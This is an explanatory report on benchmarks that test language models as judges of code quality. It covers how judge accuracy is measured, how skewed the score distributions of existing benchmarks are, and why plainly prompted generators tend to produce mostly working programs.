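# Why code written by language models clusters at high quality scores, and how benchmarks for code judges correct for it

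## Language models as judges of code, and the benchmarks that test them

A code judge is a large language model, working alone or with tools such as a program runner, that scores programs or picks the better of two. Software developers and researchers use code judges when they have neither an adequate test suite nor an available reviewer. To check whether a judge's verdicts are reliable, researchers build a judge benchmark, which consists of programming tasks, programs that attempt them, and a true score for each program, meaning the score that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A second language model, the generator, usually writes the programs. Testing a judge requires programs of every quality, from ready to ship to useless, but a capable generator asked only to solve each task may write mostly good ones. The remaining faulty programs can be too few and too similar to test a judge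 properly.

### Why models judge code at all

The obvious way to evaluate a program is to run it. Programmers do this with unit tests, which run one piece of a program on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. A unit test for a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. But tests take work to write and run. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering, points out that somebody has to design the test suite and set up an environment in which the code will run. For some jobs, such as web scraping or training an AI model, good tests are hard to write.

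Existing tests are not always reliable either. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked the tests of CoderEval, a collection of 230 Java and 230 Python problems, before relying on them. An empty function passed the tests for nine of the Java problems, and a function that only returned a placeholder such as null or 0 passed for another 17. Tests can also be too strict. Some benchmarks take theirs from pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), and OpenAI has noted that a test a developer wrote to check one specific change can reject other valid solutions to the same problem.

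It takes less work to compare the program's text with a reference program already known to be correct, such as the sort function that the problem's author wrote for the sorting task. CodeBLEU, a common metric of this kind, combines overlap in wording, grammatical structure and the way data moves through the code. It needs no test suite, but it can give a correct program a low score because it differs from the reference. For example, a hand-written loop and a call to a built-in routine may both sort the list but share almost no code.

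That leaves human reviewers, who are slow and expensive. He and colleagues cite a poll in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. In companies, the problem is now volume. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The firm reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer's load had also roughly doubled, automated review covered more of the changes than human review did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39 to 46% of respondents used AI to generate review comments with a person in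 the loop, and 13 to 23% let it generate them autonomously.

Judges are also used where no person checks their verdicts, so a wrong verdict directly affects the next step of the work. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes programming agents in which a judge ranks candidate patches before the system compiles or tests them, and decides when to stop or ask for human review.

A further reason is that even better tests would check only functional correctness, meaning whether a program does what the task demands (for example, whether a sorting function returns a sorted list). Code quality covers attributes that do not show in the program's behaviour, chiefly readability (a variable is named "total_price" rather than "x") and maintainability (a tax rate is stored in one place, so it need be changed only once). *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which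 presents a benchmark from the company Cognition, describes a task that called for a new function through which all of a program's warnings should pass. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same for now, but if someone changes where the function sends its text, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. FrontierCode treats this as grounds for rejection.

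METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-generated pull requests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. Some had functional faults that the tests missed, and others were badly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, so the figure may not apply to current models, but it does show that a test suite can miss many of the problems a reviewer would find. FrontierCode accordingly uses tests to check behaviour wherever possible and a language model to judge quality. The model scores the change against a written criterion, and the change passes if the score reaches a threshold.

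### What a judge receives and returns

A survey by He and colleagues defines a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the program or programs being judged and, optionally, a reference program. It returns a result, and sometimes an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The results take three main forms in the benchmarks relevant here.

The simplest judgment is pass or fail. Crupi and colleagues gave their judges a description of the function to write, its signature (its name, inputs and output type) and a candidate implementation. In one version of the prompt, the judge had to answer 0 for a wrong implementation or 1 for a correct one and give a rationale. They withheld the reference program because a reviewer of new code would not have one.

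A graded score carries more information because it can distinguish a program with one misplaced boundary check from one that is beyond repair. Its usefulness also depends heavily on how the grades are defined. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, object to five-point scales with labels like "slightly helpful", which two careful raters can interpret differently. Their scale runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much work a program still needs before it can be deployed.

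In the third form, the judge sees two programs and names the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) consists of 5,352 such pairs. In its code-writing part, one program in each pair passes every unit test for the task and the other fails at least one. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The order of the programs should not matter, but swapping them changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%, so Jiang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports a separate accuracy for choices that stay the same after a swap, and finds that its 13 automated judges fall short of human agreement.

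Jiang and colleagues had ten models score the programs in each pair, one working and one broken, separately from 1 to 5. In around half the pairs, both programs got the same score. Direct comparison forces the judge to choose, which helps in picking between two patches but is of little use to someone deciding whether to ship a single patch.

### How a benchmark tests a judge

A benchmark tests a judge by comparing its output on a set of programs with their true scores. A pass-or-fail verdict can be a true positive (TP, a working program passed), a true negative (TN, a faulty program failed), a false positive (FP, a faulty program passed) or a false negative (FN, a working program failed). Accuracy, the share of right verdicts, combines the two kinds of error. In the test by Crupi and colleagues, the best of eight judges, GPT-4-turbo, passed 72% of the correct Java programs and 50% of the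 wrong ones. That model is now several generations old, but its results show why a judge's performance on correct and wrong programs should be reported separately.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) draws on all four boxes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. With five working and five faulty programs, a judge that gets four of each right has an MCC of (16 − 1)/25, or 0.6. Wang and colleagues used the MCC to compare different kinds of judgement, using judges built on two 2025 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Most of the judges scored above 0.75 at spotting programs unfit for repair. A simple scoring prompt reached 0.35 to 0.40 on functional correctness. The judges scored 0.05 to 0.15 at telling excellent code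 from code that works but is poorly written.

Graded scores require other measures, such as rank correlation, which measures how well the judge puts the programs in the right order, regardless of the scores it gives them. Kendall's version takes the number of program pairs that the judge and benchmark put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Spearman's version correlates the programs' positions in the two rankings. If three programs have true scores of 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, both versions give a perfect correlation of 1.

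Absolute agreement is stricter, since the numbers themselves have to match. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For the same three programs, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between two scores. The judge scores each program two points low, so the observed disagreement is 4. Pairing the six scores at random also gives 4 on average, so alpha is 0, no better than chance, even though the judge ranks the programs perfectly. Real judges show a smaller gap between ranking and agreement. After excluding programs unfit for repair, Wang and colleagues measured a best Spearman rank correlation of 0.49, and the same judge's alpha was 0.20. Which figure matters depends on the task. Picking the best of ten patches requires only the correct order, but a rule such as "merge anything that scores 4 or more" is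 worthless if the judge's scores are consistently too high or too low.

All of these measures assume that the true score is accurate. A score based on unit tests is only as good as the tests. When the score comes from human raters, benchmark makers commonly take the median or mean of several opinions, which can differ widely. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a set of 124 Java snippets that nine students had rated for readability. The students' alpha with one another was only 0.23. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight gave an alpha of 0.40, which is a fairer standard for a judge. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached 0.17 to 0.19 against the students' median, below the 0.28 of an older model, Mistral Large. Two methods that combine several model verdicts scored 0.46 and 0.52, statistically indistinguishable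 from the human standard. Because the students disagreed so much, it is hard to know how much of a low score is due to the judge. Professionals disagree as well. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

### Skew in the data and bias in the judge

Every test of a judge involves two sets of scores that are easy to confuse. The first is the benchmark's score distribution, the share of its programs at each true score, which the benchmark's makers set before any judge runs. If most programs score near the top and few near the bottom, the distribution is skewed, and the low-scoring programs form a thin error tail. The second is the distribution of scores the judge gives, which depends on both the programs and the judge. A judge that scores too harshly or too leniently is biased, and this can happen even on a benchmark whose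 programs are spread evenly across the true scores.

Wang and colleagues deliberately spread the programs in their benchmark, AXIOMBench, almost evenly over the scale. Among the programs with true scores from 1 to 5, the average true score was 2.944. The most generous of their language-model judges averaged 2.358, and the others averaged 38.5 to 52.9% below the true average. Because the data had almost no skew, these low averages reflect the judges' bias. In other tests judges have been too lenient, as GPT-4-turbo was with the faulty Java programs, but the same model was too harsh on Python, where it recognised only 46% of the correct programs. A judge's bias can also change when the code does not. Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant material to the prompt of a GPT-based judge that was choosing between unit tests, and its accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51%.

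A judge can match the benchmark's distribution of scores without being good at judging individual programs. On AXIOMBench, scores from ChrF++, a metric that counts the characters and words a program shares with a reference program, were distributed much more like the true scores than any language model's were. But their rank correlation with the true scores was only 0.13, which means that ChrF++ gave about the right number of high and low scores, but largely to the wrong programs.

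A judge that awards an average of 4.6 out of 5 may be lenient, or the code may be good, and we need the true scores to tell which. A lenient judge is also hard to detect when the benchmark is skewed toward good code, since most of the programs deserve the high marks it gives them.

On a benchmark of 93 working programs and seven faulty ones, a script that always prints "correct" gets 93 of 100 verdicts right. A judge that finds all seven faulty programs but wrongly rejects ten working ones gets 90 right, so its accuracy is lower than the script's. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) reverses the order, with 0.61 for the judge and, by convention, 0 for the script, but no measure can make up for the shortage of faulty programs. With only seven, each additional miss lowers the detection rate by 14 percentage points. If five of the seven have the same off-by-one error in a loop, only two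 programs test whether a judge can catch any other kind of mistake.

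## How uneven the scores in existing benchmarks are

A 93 to 7 split between two possible verdicts is clearly lopsided. Imbalance is harder to judge by eye on a five- or six-point scale, and comparing several benchmarks requires a single number for each. In their paper on AXIOMBench, Wang and colleagues use normalised entropy (S), which is 0 when every program has the same score and 1 when the programs are spread evenly across all possible scores.

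### Normalised entropy

The formula is

S = −Σ p_k log_N p_k

where N is the number of possible scores, p_k is the share of programs with the k-th score, and the sum runs over all N scores. A score that no program has adds nothing. Taking the logarithm to base N puts the top of the range at 1. With five scores and a fifth of the programs at each, log₅(1/5) is −1, so each score adds 1/5 and the total is 1.

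Suppose a benchmark has 100 programs with true scores from 1 to 5, and 60 of them have the top score. The second column below shows the full invented distribution.

| Score | Share of programs | −p log₅ p | Share at or below this score | The same for an even spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.049 | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| 2 | 5% | 0.093 | 7% | 40% | 33 points |
| 3 | 8% | 0.126 | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
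| 4 | 25% | 0.215 | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| 5 | 60% | 0.190 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The third column adds up to an S of 0.67, close to the 0.68 of a benchmark with its programs split equally among three of the five scores. The invented benchmark's mean score is 4.36. On AXIOMBench's scale, a program that scores 3 or more works, so by that standard 93 of the programs work and seven are faulty.

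If the percentages were reversed, so that 60% of the programs scored 1 and only 2% scored 5, the mean would fall to 1.64 and most of the code would be useless. S would still be 0.67, because the formula would add the same five terms in a different order. S doesn't depend on which score has which percentage, so a low value shows that some scores are much more common than others, but not whether good or bad programs are overrepresented.

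### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance does take account of the order of the scores. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of programs moved multiplied by the number of points each one moves. To even out the invented benchmark, 18 programs would have to move from 5 to 1, 15 from 5 to 2, seven from 5 to 3 and five from 4 to 3. That is 72 + 45 + 14 + 5 = 136 points of movement for 100 programs, or a distance of 1.36. On an ordered scale, adding up the gaps in the last column of the table gives the same result: 0.18 + 0.33 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.36. The largest possible distance from an even spread on this scale is 2, when every program scores 1 or every program scores 5.

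The distance from an even spread changes under some rearrangements of the shares that leave S unchanged. If the shares were 2, 25, 60, 8 and 5%, with the peak in the middle, S would still be 0.67, but the distance would drop from 1.36 to 0.73. The distance doesn't show the direction of a skew, though. The reversed benchmark is also 1.36 from even, because an even spread is symmetric. Only the mean distinguishes the original benchmark from the reversed one, but it isn't enough by itself, because a benchmark in which every program scores 3 has the same mean as a perfectly even one.

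Wang and colleagues use earth mover's distance differently, to compare the scores a judge gives with the true scores. On the AXIOMBench programs with true scores from 1 to 5, the distance for five of the six language-model judges is within 0.001 of the amount by which the judge's mean score is too low. The two can match only if all the movement needed to turn one distribution into the other is in one direction, so these judges were too harsh along the whole scale. The sixth judge had a distance of 0.752 but a mean only 0.586 too low, so some of the movement was in the other direction.

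### How the choice of scale changes S

S also depends on how finely a benchmark divides its scores. If the invented benchmark recorded only whether each program works, S for the same 100 programs would be 0.37 instead of 0.67. If it split each of its five grades into two equally common half-grades, S would rise to 0.77. Two values of S are strictly comparable only when the benchmarks have the same number of possible scores, and published comparisons do not meet that condition.

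S can also be fairly high when one score is missing from the data. If four of five scores are equally common and the fifth never occurs, S is 0.86. If the missing score is the lowest one, the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can recognise the worst programs.

### Five benchmarks compared

Wang and colleagues report S for AXIOMBench and four earlier benchmarks. Human experts set the true scores in two of the four. *CodeVisionary* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presented one of these, built to test a judge of the same name. The other comes from *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It has no name, so this report calls it "the twelve-model dataset", after the number of models that generated its code. The remaining two benchmarks take their true scores from running the code. One was presented in *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), and the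 other is CodeJudgeBench, which pairs working programs with broken ones.

| Benchmark | Programs | Tasks | True scores | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeVisionary | 363 | 121 | Experts, 0 to 4 | 0.675 |
| CodeJudge-Eval | 1,860 | 457 | Execution, several verdicts | 0.785 |
| Twelve-model dataset | 300 | 100 | Experts, 1 to 5 | 0.950 |
| AXIOMBench | 1,962 | 388 | Tests and an expert, 0 to 5 | 0.997 |
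| CodeJudgeBench | 10,704 | 5,352 | Execution, pass or fail | 1.000 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low values to unconstrained prompting, asking a generator to solve a task without controlling how good the result should be. They write that relying on it leads to benchmarks "inevitably skewing toward high-quality code". Whether the table supports this explanation depends on where each benchmark's programs came from.

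### CodeVisionary

CodeVisionary best fits the claim that scores cluster at the high end. Wang, Gao and colleagues started from CodeArena, a human-curated set of 397 programming tasks graded easy, medium or hard. They kept the hard ones, except those that depend on particular software such as MATLAB, which left 121 tasks in 23 programming languages. GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered every task. Two experts scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled disagreements. A 4 means the answer solves the problem, a 3 means it needs a slight change, and a 1 means it would be easier to write the solution from scratch.

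The result, 0.675, is almost exactly the S of the invented benchmark, but this doesn't show that the two distributions have the same shape. Shares of 37, 37 and 26% at any three of the five scores also give 0.675. Whatever the CodeVisionary distribution is, reversing it so that the highest scores become the lowest would give the same value too. There may be more middling or poor answers than good ones, since the tasks were chosen to be hard and one of the three generators was much weaker than the others.

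Correlations between automated judges and human experts give some indirect evidence of how the scores vary with the model that wrote the code. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested four automated judges, all running on GPT-4o, and measured each one's Pearson correlation with the experts (how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line). All four agreed with the experts most on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers and least on GPT-4o's. For the CodeVisionary judge, the correlations were 0.329 on GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.312 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.218 on GPT-4o. They suspect that GPT-4o favours its own answers. The same pattern could arise if the experts gave most of GPT-4o's answers similar scores, leaving little difference for a judge to detect. The correlations can't show which explanation is right, and even if the second is, the similar scores were not necessarily high.

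### The twelve-model dataset

Wang, Guo and colleagues sampled 50 tasks that ask for a translation from one programming language to another and 50 that ask for a function matching a description. The 300 programs in the table exclude a third set of 50 tasks, which ask for English summaries of code. For each task, they picked three models at random from a pool of 12 open code models, with 1.3 billion to 34 billion parameters, and asked each for a solution. This procedure doesn't constrain the quality of the answers, and Wang and colleagues cite the dataset, alongside CodeVisionary, as an example of unconstrained prompting. Yet its S is 0.950 in their table, so unconstrained prompting does not inevitably produce a skew.

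The most likely explanation is that the generators were weak enough, and different enough from one another, to fail to varying degrees. The choice of tasks also contributed. In a first attempt at the function-writing part, the models had to use other parts of a codebase but received only the names of those parts. Their code was so hard to interpret that the researchers thought human scores would be nearly meaningless. Because unconstrained prompting had produced too much bad code, Wang, Guo and colleagues made the tasks easier. They chose new ones with at most five such dependencies and had GPT-4o write a short description of each dependency.

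Two raters scored each answer on how well it met the instruction and on its intrinsic quality, then each gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The average of the two overall scores became the true score. For example, one task was to translate into Python a C program that generated pseudo-random numbers from a fixed starting value. The model replaced the program's own method with Python's standard random-number function and never passed it the starting value, so the output would differ. The two overall scores for this translation averaged 3.25.

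A score like 3.25 complicates the calculation of S. The average of two whole numbers can end only in .0 or .5, so at least one rater must have used fractions, and there are more than five possible true scores. Wang and colleagues do not state how they grouped the scores, and a different grouping might have made the S of 0.950 somewhat higher or lower.

The dataset also combines two kinds of task, which can hide skew. If half the programs in a benchmark followed the invented distribution and the other half followed its mirror image, the pooled shares would be 31, 15, 8, 15 and 31%. Each half would have an S of 0.67, but the whole would have an S of 0.93. The scores for the translations and for the newly written functions could therefore each be less even than the combined scores. But they cannot both be as top-heavy as the invented benchmark, because 60% of all programs would then be at the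 top of a five-point scale, and S could not exceed 0.76 even if the rest were spread evenly.

An S of 0.950 is also compatible with a mild lean toward good code. If 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20% of programs scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, S would be 0.96, although three times as many programs would have a 4 as a 1. The human scores in this study seem to lean that way. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that the scores peak between 0.6 and 0.8 of the way up the scale, or about 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. They define a 5 as close to perfect, and a 3 or 4 as having major or minor problems but still making sense. So the most common program was flawed but usable.

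Researchers have also had to worry about the opposite imbalance, too many low-quality answers. In an older study, *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) had 12 developers rate short Python solutions to 472 questions in the CoNaLa dataset, which come from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Five models, from a simple baseline to OpenAI's early code model Codex, answered every question. The developers used the 0-to-4 scale that CodeVisionary later adopted, and each of the 2,360 answers was rated 4.5 times on average. The researchers chose CoNaLa partly because the best models did moderately well on it, so the answers would include both good and bad ones. On another dataset, Docstrings, the best model did so poorly that most of the snippets would have been poor, and raters would have struggled to tell them apart.

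Evtikhiev and colleagues also wanted the models' answers to the same task to vary in quality. S does not measure this when it is calculated for a whole benchmark. If all three answers scored 5 on half the tasks and 1 on the other half, the pooled scores would be split equally between the extremes, but the benchmark could not test whether a judge can choose the best answer to a task.

### The benchmarks scored by running code

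In CodeJudge-Eval, a judge decides whether a program is correct and, if it isn't, what kind of error it has, including failure to compile. Its S of 0.785 means that some verdicts are clearly more common than others, but it doesn't show whether "correct" is one of the common ones. S is highest when all verdicts are equally common, and since several of them describe different failures, most programs in such a benchmark would be faulty. With one verdict for correct programs and four for failures, for example, only 20% of programs would be correct. S could fall below 1 because the benchmark has more correct programs than this even spread, or because one kind of failure, such as code that does not compile, is rare.

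The mean and earth mover's distance also don't help much when a benchmark's scores are verdicts. Both need scores in order, and a program that prints a wrong answer isn't obviously one point better than a program that crashes. For these benchmarks, the counts of each verdict are more informative than any summary of them.

CodeJudgeBench gets a perfect S of 1.000 by design, since every pair adds one good response and one bad one, whatever the generator's usual failure rate. *Bias in the Loop* notes that, besides ordinary solutions, the benchmark covers repairs to faulty code and the writing of unit tests. Because there are only two possible scores, S doesn't measure how bad the bad responses are. A solution that fails one obscure test and a solution that fails every test both count as failures, so a benchmark could have a perfect S even if almost all its faulty responses were near misses.

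### What the comparison leaves open

AXIOMBench's scores are spread almost evenly across its six-point scale. Of its 1,962 programs, 330 have a true score of 0, which is almost exactly a sixth. Without them, S for the remaining 1,632 is 0.995. The mean score of those 1,632 is 2.944, slightly below the 3 that an even spread would give, so there are slightly more programs toward the low end.

The scores are spread almost evenly partly because Wang and colleagues damaged good programs in controlled ways, and partly because they capped the number of programs they selected for each intended score. Such a cap would even out any collection that had enough programs at every level. The human expert later changed 27% of the intended scores, but the distribution stayed nearly flat, which suggests that the changes roughly cancelled out across the scale.

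The gap between CodeVisionary's 0.675 and AXIOMBench's 0.997 therefore doesn't measure the effect of constraints. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, generators, raters, scoring scales and methods of selecting programs. No other pair of rows in the table compares constrained with unconstrained generation while keeping the rest the same. To do that, researchers would have one generator attempt the same tasks twice, once with a plain request for a solution and once with a target quality. They would keep every program and have the same raters score them all without knowing which run each came from. Publishing the number of programs at each score would then show the direction and size of any skew.

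The two expert-scored datasets are also limited as evidence about current models because their code came from older ones. The 12 open models date from August 2023 to September 2024, and GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o belong to the same period. The near-even spread of scores in the twelve-model dataset depended on models that often got things partly wrong. A stronger model given the same 100 tasks would probably make fewer of those partial mistakes and so score higher on the same prompt.

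## Why unconstrained prompting produces mostly good programs

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew in earlier benchmarks to unconstrained prompting, but they did not score the programs their own generators write when given a plain request. Researchers studying other questions have measured most of the steps between such a request and a finished set of programs. Their results support the claim for some generators and tasks and contradict it for others.

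### The score distribution as a mixture

A benchmark's score distribution is a weighted average of many smaller ones, one for each pairing of a task with a generator:

P(s) = Σ_t Σ_g w(t, g) · P(s | t, g)

P(s) is the share of programs with true score s. The weight w(t, g) is the number of programs generator g wrote for task t, divided by the total number of programs. P(s | t, g) is the chance that an attempt by g at t earns score s.

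Suppose two models get the same prompt for every task. The strong model writes a working program 95% of the time on easy tasks and 50% of the time on hard ones, while the weak model does so 70% and 10% of the time. If 80% of the tasks are easy, 86% of the strong model's programs work (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50), compared with 58% of the weak model's. If 80% of the tasks are hard instead, 59% of the strong model's programs work.

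Benchmark makers may then drop some of the programs. If they keep a share k(s) of those with score s, the distribution becomes

P(s) · k(s) / Σ_r P(r) · k(r)

where the sum runs over all scores r. Discarding more bad programs than good ones adds skew even though the generator hasn't changed. Neither formula shows whether two faulty programs share the same fault, which matters just as much when the programs have to test a judge.

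### Training rewards working code

A language model first learns to predict text, including code with bugs. Developers then train it to write code that works by filtering the training data, fine-tuning on solutions that pass tests, and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the reward is typically 1 if a program passes its unit tests and 0 if it doesn't, even if it comes close. The average reward is therefore the success rate on a single attempt, so this training directly aims to increase the share of programs that pass.

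Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning of this kind. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model with only a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. On a set of maths problems, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The trained models were better on one try, and the untrained ones caught up and overtook them when both had many.

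The same pattern appeared in code. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems and a stronger 14-billion-parameter model, DeepCoder. Both started from versions that were already fine-tuned, so comparing each model with its starting version isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The success rate on one try is what matters for a judge benchmark, because its makers usually collect a single answer per model and task, as CodeVisionary's did.

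Whether training lowers the success rate over many tries depends on the method. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), adding guidance from a teacher model on tasks near or beyond the limit of the trained model's ability raised both pass@1 and pass@256. Training raises the share of good first attempts in either case.

The evidence on the other two kinds of training is less direct. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of tries, but they showed this for maths rather than code. There is reason to expect filtered data to affect code, because models reproduce bugs they have read. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that 44% of the bugs seven models produced were identical to bugs from the projects' own history.

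That study also shows that training does not always skew a model's output toward high quality. The models had to complete passages of code where programmers had made mistakes before. On average, they wrote about as many buggy completions as correct ones (149 against 151), and GPT-4's accuracy was 12%, compared with 30% on ordinary code. These are older models, but they were all trained on large amounts of mostly working code.

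### Models repeat their typical answers

When several answers would do equally well, a trained model tends to give the same one again and again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this loss of variety to the people who rate answers for preference training, the stage at which developers adjust a model toward answers that people like. Their hypothesis is that raters favour familiar text. They write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

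r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the model before preference training, and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters prefer typical answers even when these are no more useful.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had equal correctness ratings, but raters still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

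If training then maximises this reward while a penalty of strength β holds the model close to its earlier behaviour, the best possible result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Since γ is greater than 1, common answers become more common. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.285, γ is 3. If the earlier model wrote three equally useful programs 60, 30 and 10% of the time, their shares become 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4%.

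This makes programs more alike, but not necessarily better. Suppose the model has two candidate programs for a task, one of which has a fault that raters don't notice. With a γ of 3, training raises the working program's share to 77% if it started at 60%, but lowers it to 23% if it started at 40%. Typicality therefore adds to the skew only on tasks where the typical program is good, which is likely for common exercises and less likely for unusual ones.

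Zhang and colleagues tested their account on jokes, stories, simulated dialogue and similar text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also studied text other than code and found a more extreme collapse. When the prompt called for a uniform choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the top option scored over 14 higher than the others on the model's internal log scale, which makes it more than a million times as likely at the standard temperature (the setting that controls randomness).

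The repetition is well documented for code, but its cause is unclear. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest-style problems in five languages, with five samples for every combination of model, language and prompt. It measured the similarity between programs with CodeBLEU, the metric described earlier. In C++, two programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. One of the three prompts asked for unconventional or creative solutions, but it barely changed the similarity and lowered the share of fully correct programs only slightly, from 40.0% to 37.8%. These results show that models repeat themselves, but determining how much of the repetition comes from the raters would require the same models before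 preference training.

Fine-tuning also does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, could move diversity toward its target, raising it in models that varied too little and lowering it in those that varied too much. Preference training is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the skew in code quality.

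### Many tasks are either easy or out of reach

A generator's success rate on a task changes quickly with difficulty. A simple model of this, common in educational testing, sets the success rate at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the generator's ability and d the task's difficulty. The rate lies between 20 and 80% only when a and d are within about 1.4 points of each other. If a benchmark's difficulties are spread evenly over 14 points, centred on the generator's ability, about 20% of the tasks fall in that middle band, 40% are easier and 40% are harder. For a generator 4.2 points more able, the middle band still holds about 20%, but 70% of the tasks are now easier and only 10% harder. The more widely the difficulties range, the smaller the middle becomes.

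Real success rates follow this pattern only in part. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added, yet success averaged over many tasks improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this happens when enough tasks have success rates close to 0. After ten attempts, a task with a 50% success rate is almost certainly solved, while one with a 0.1% rate remains unsolved 99% of the time. Tasks like the second slow the improvement in the average.

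Their data came from small language models on 128 maths problems and from attempts to make larger ones comply with 159 harmful prompts. Most of the success rates were low, with maximums such as 0.01 or 0.1, so the tasks cluster near 0, with no second cluster near 1. Yue and colleagues provide evidence for both ends, again in maths, by plotting one model's success rate on each problem before and after reinforcement learning. Afterwards, more problems had rates near 1, more had a rate of exactly 0, and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2.

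The closest equivalent for code is a by-product of how Nogueira and colleagues chose their problems. They started with 1,651 problems, each with 150 solutions by six models, and dropped 71% of them. They dropped 824 as too hard, because fewer than half of the solutions passed even a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy, because more than half of the solutions passed at least 95% of the tests. The problems did cluster at both ends, though these figures pool six models, and more of the problems were at the low end.

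A generator with a middling success rate may still produce few programs with middling scores. If it solves a task half the time, it may produce five perfect programs and five useless ones. Partly correct programs were scarce in this study, too. On the 224 problems that remained, 40.2% of the solutions passed every test, 40.8% failed at least one of three basic checks, and only 19.0% passed the checks but failed another test.

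A table in *X-Coder* (2026) shows that whether scores skew high or low depends on the generator's strength. Four models each attempted the same set of machine-written contest problems. The columns give the percentage of problems on which a model's program passed a given share of the tests. The last row gives the normalised entropy (S) of each column.

| Share of tests passed | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-High |
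|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| 20 to 40% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 5% |
| 40 to 60% | 18% | 19% | 17% | 6% |
| 60 to 80% | 15% | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 13% | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| 100% | 24% | 23% | 28% | 67% |
| S | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

GPT-5-High's programs follow the distribution that Wang and colleagues describe, with two thirds at the top and a thin tail of lower scores. On the same problems, the other three models' scores were spread almost evenly. This is the most direct measurement of the skew in code, and it shows that a plain request can produce either a skewed or a nearly even distribution.

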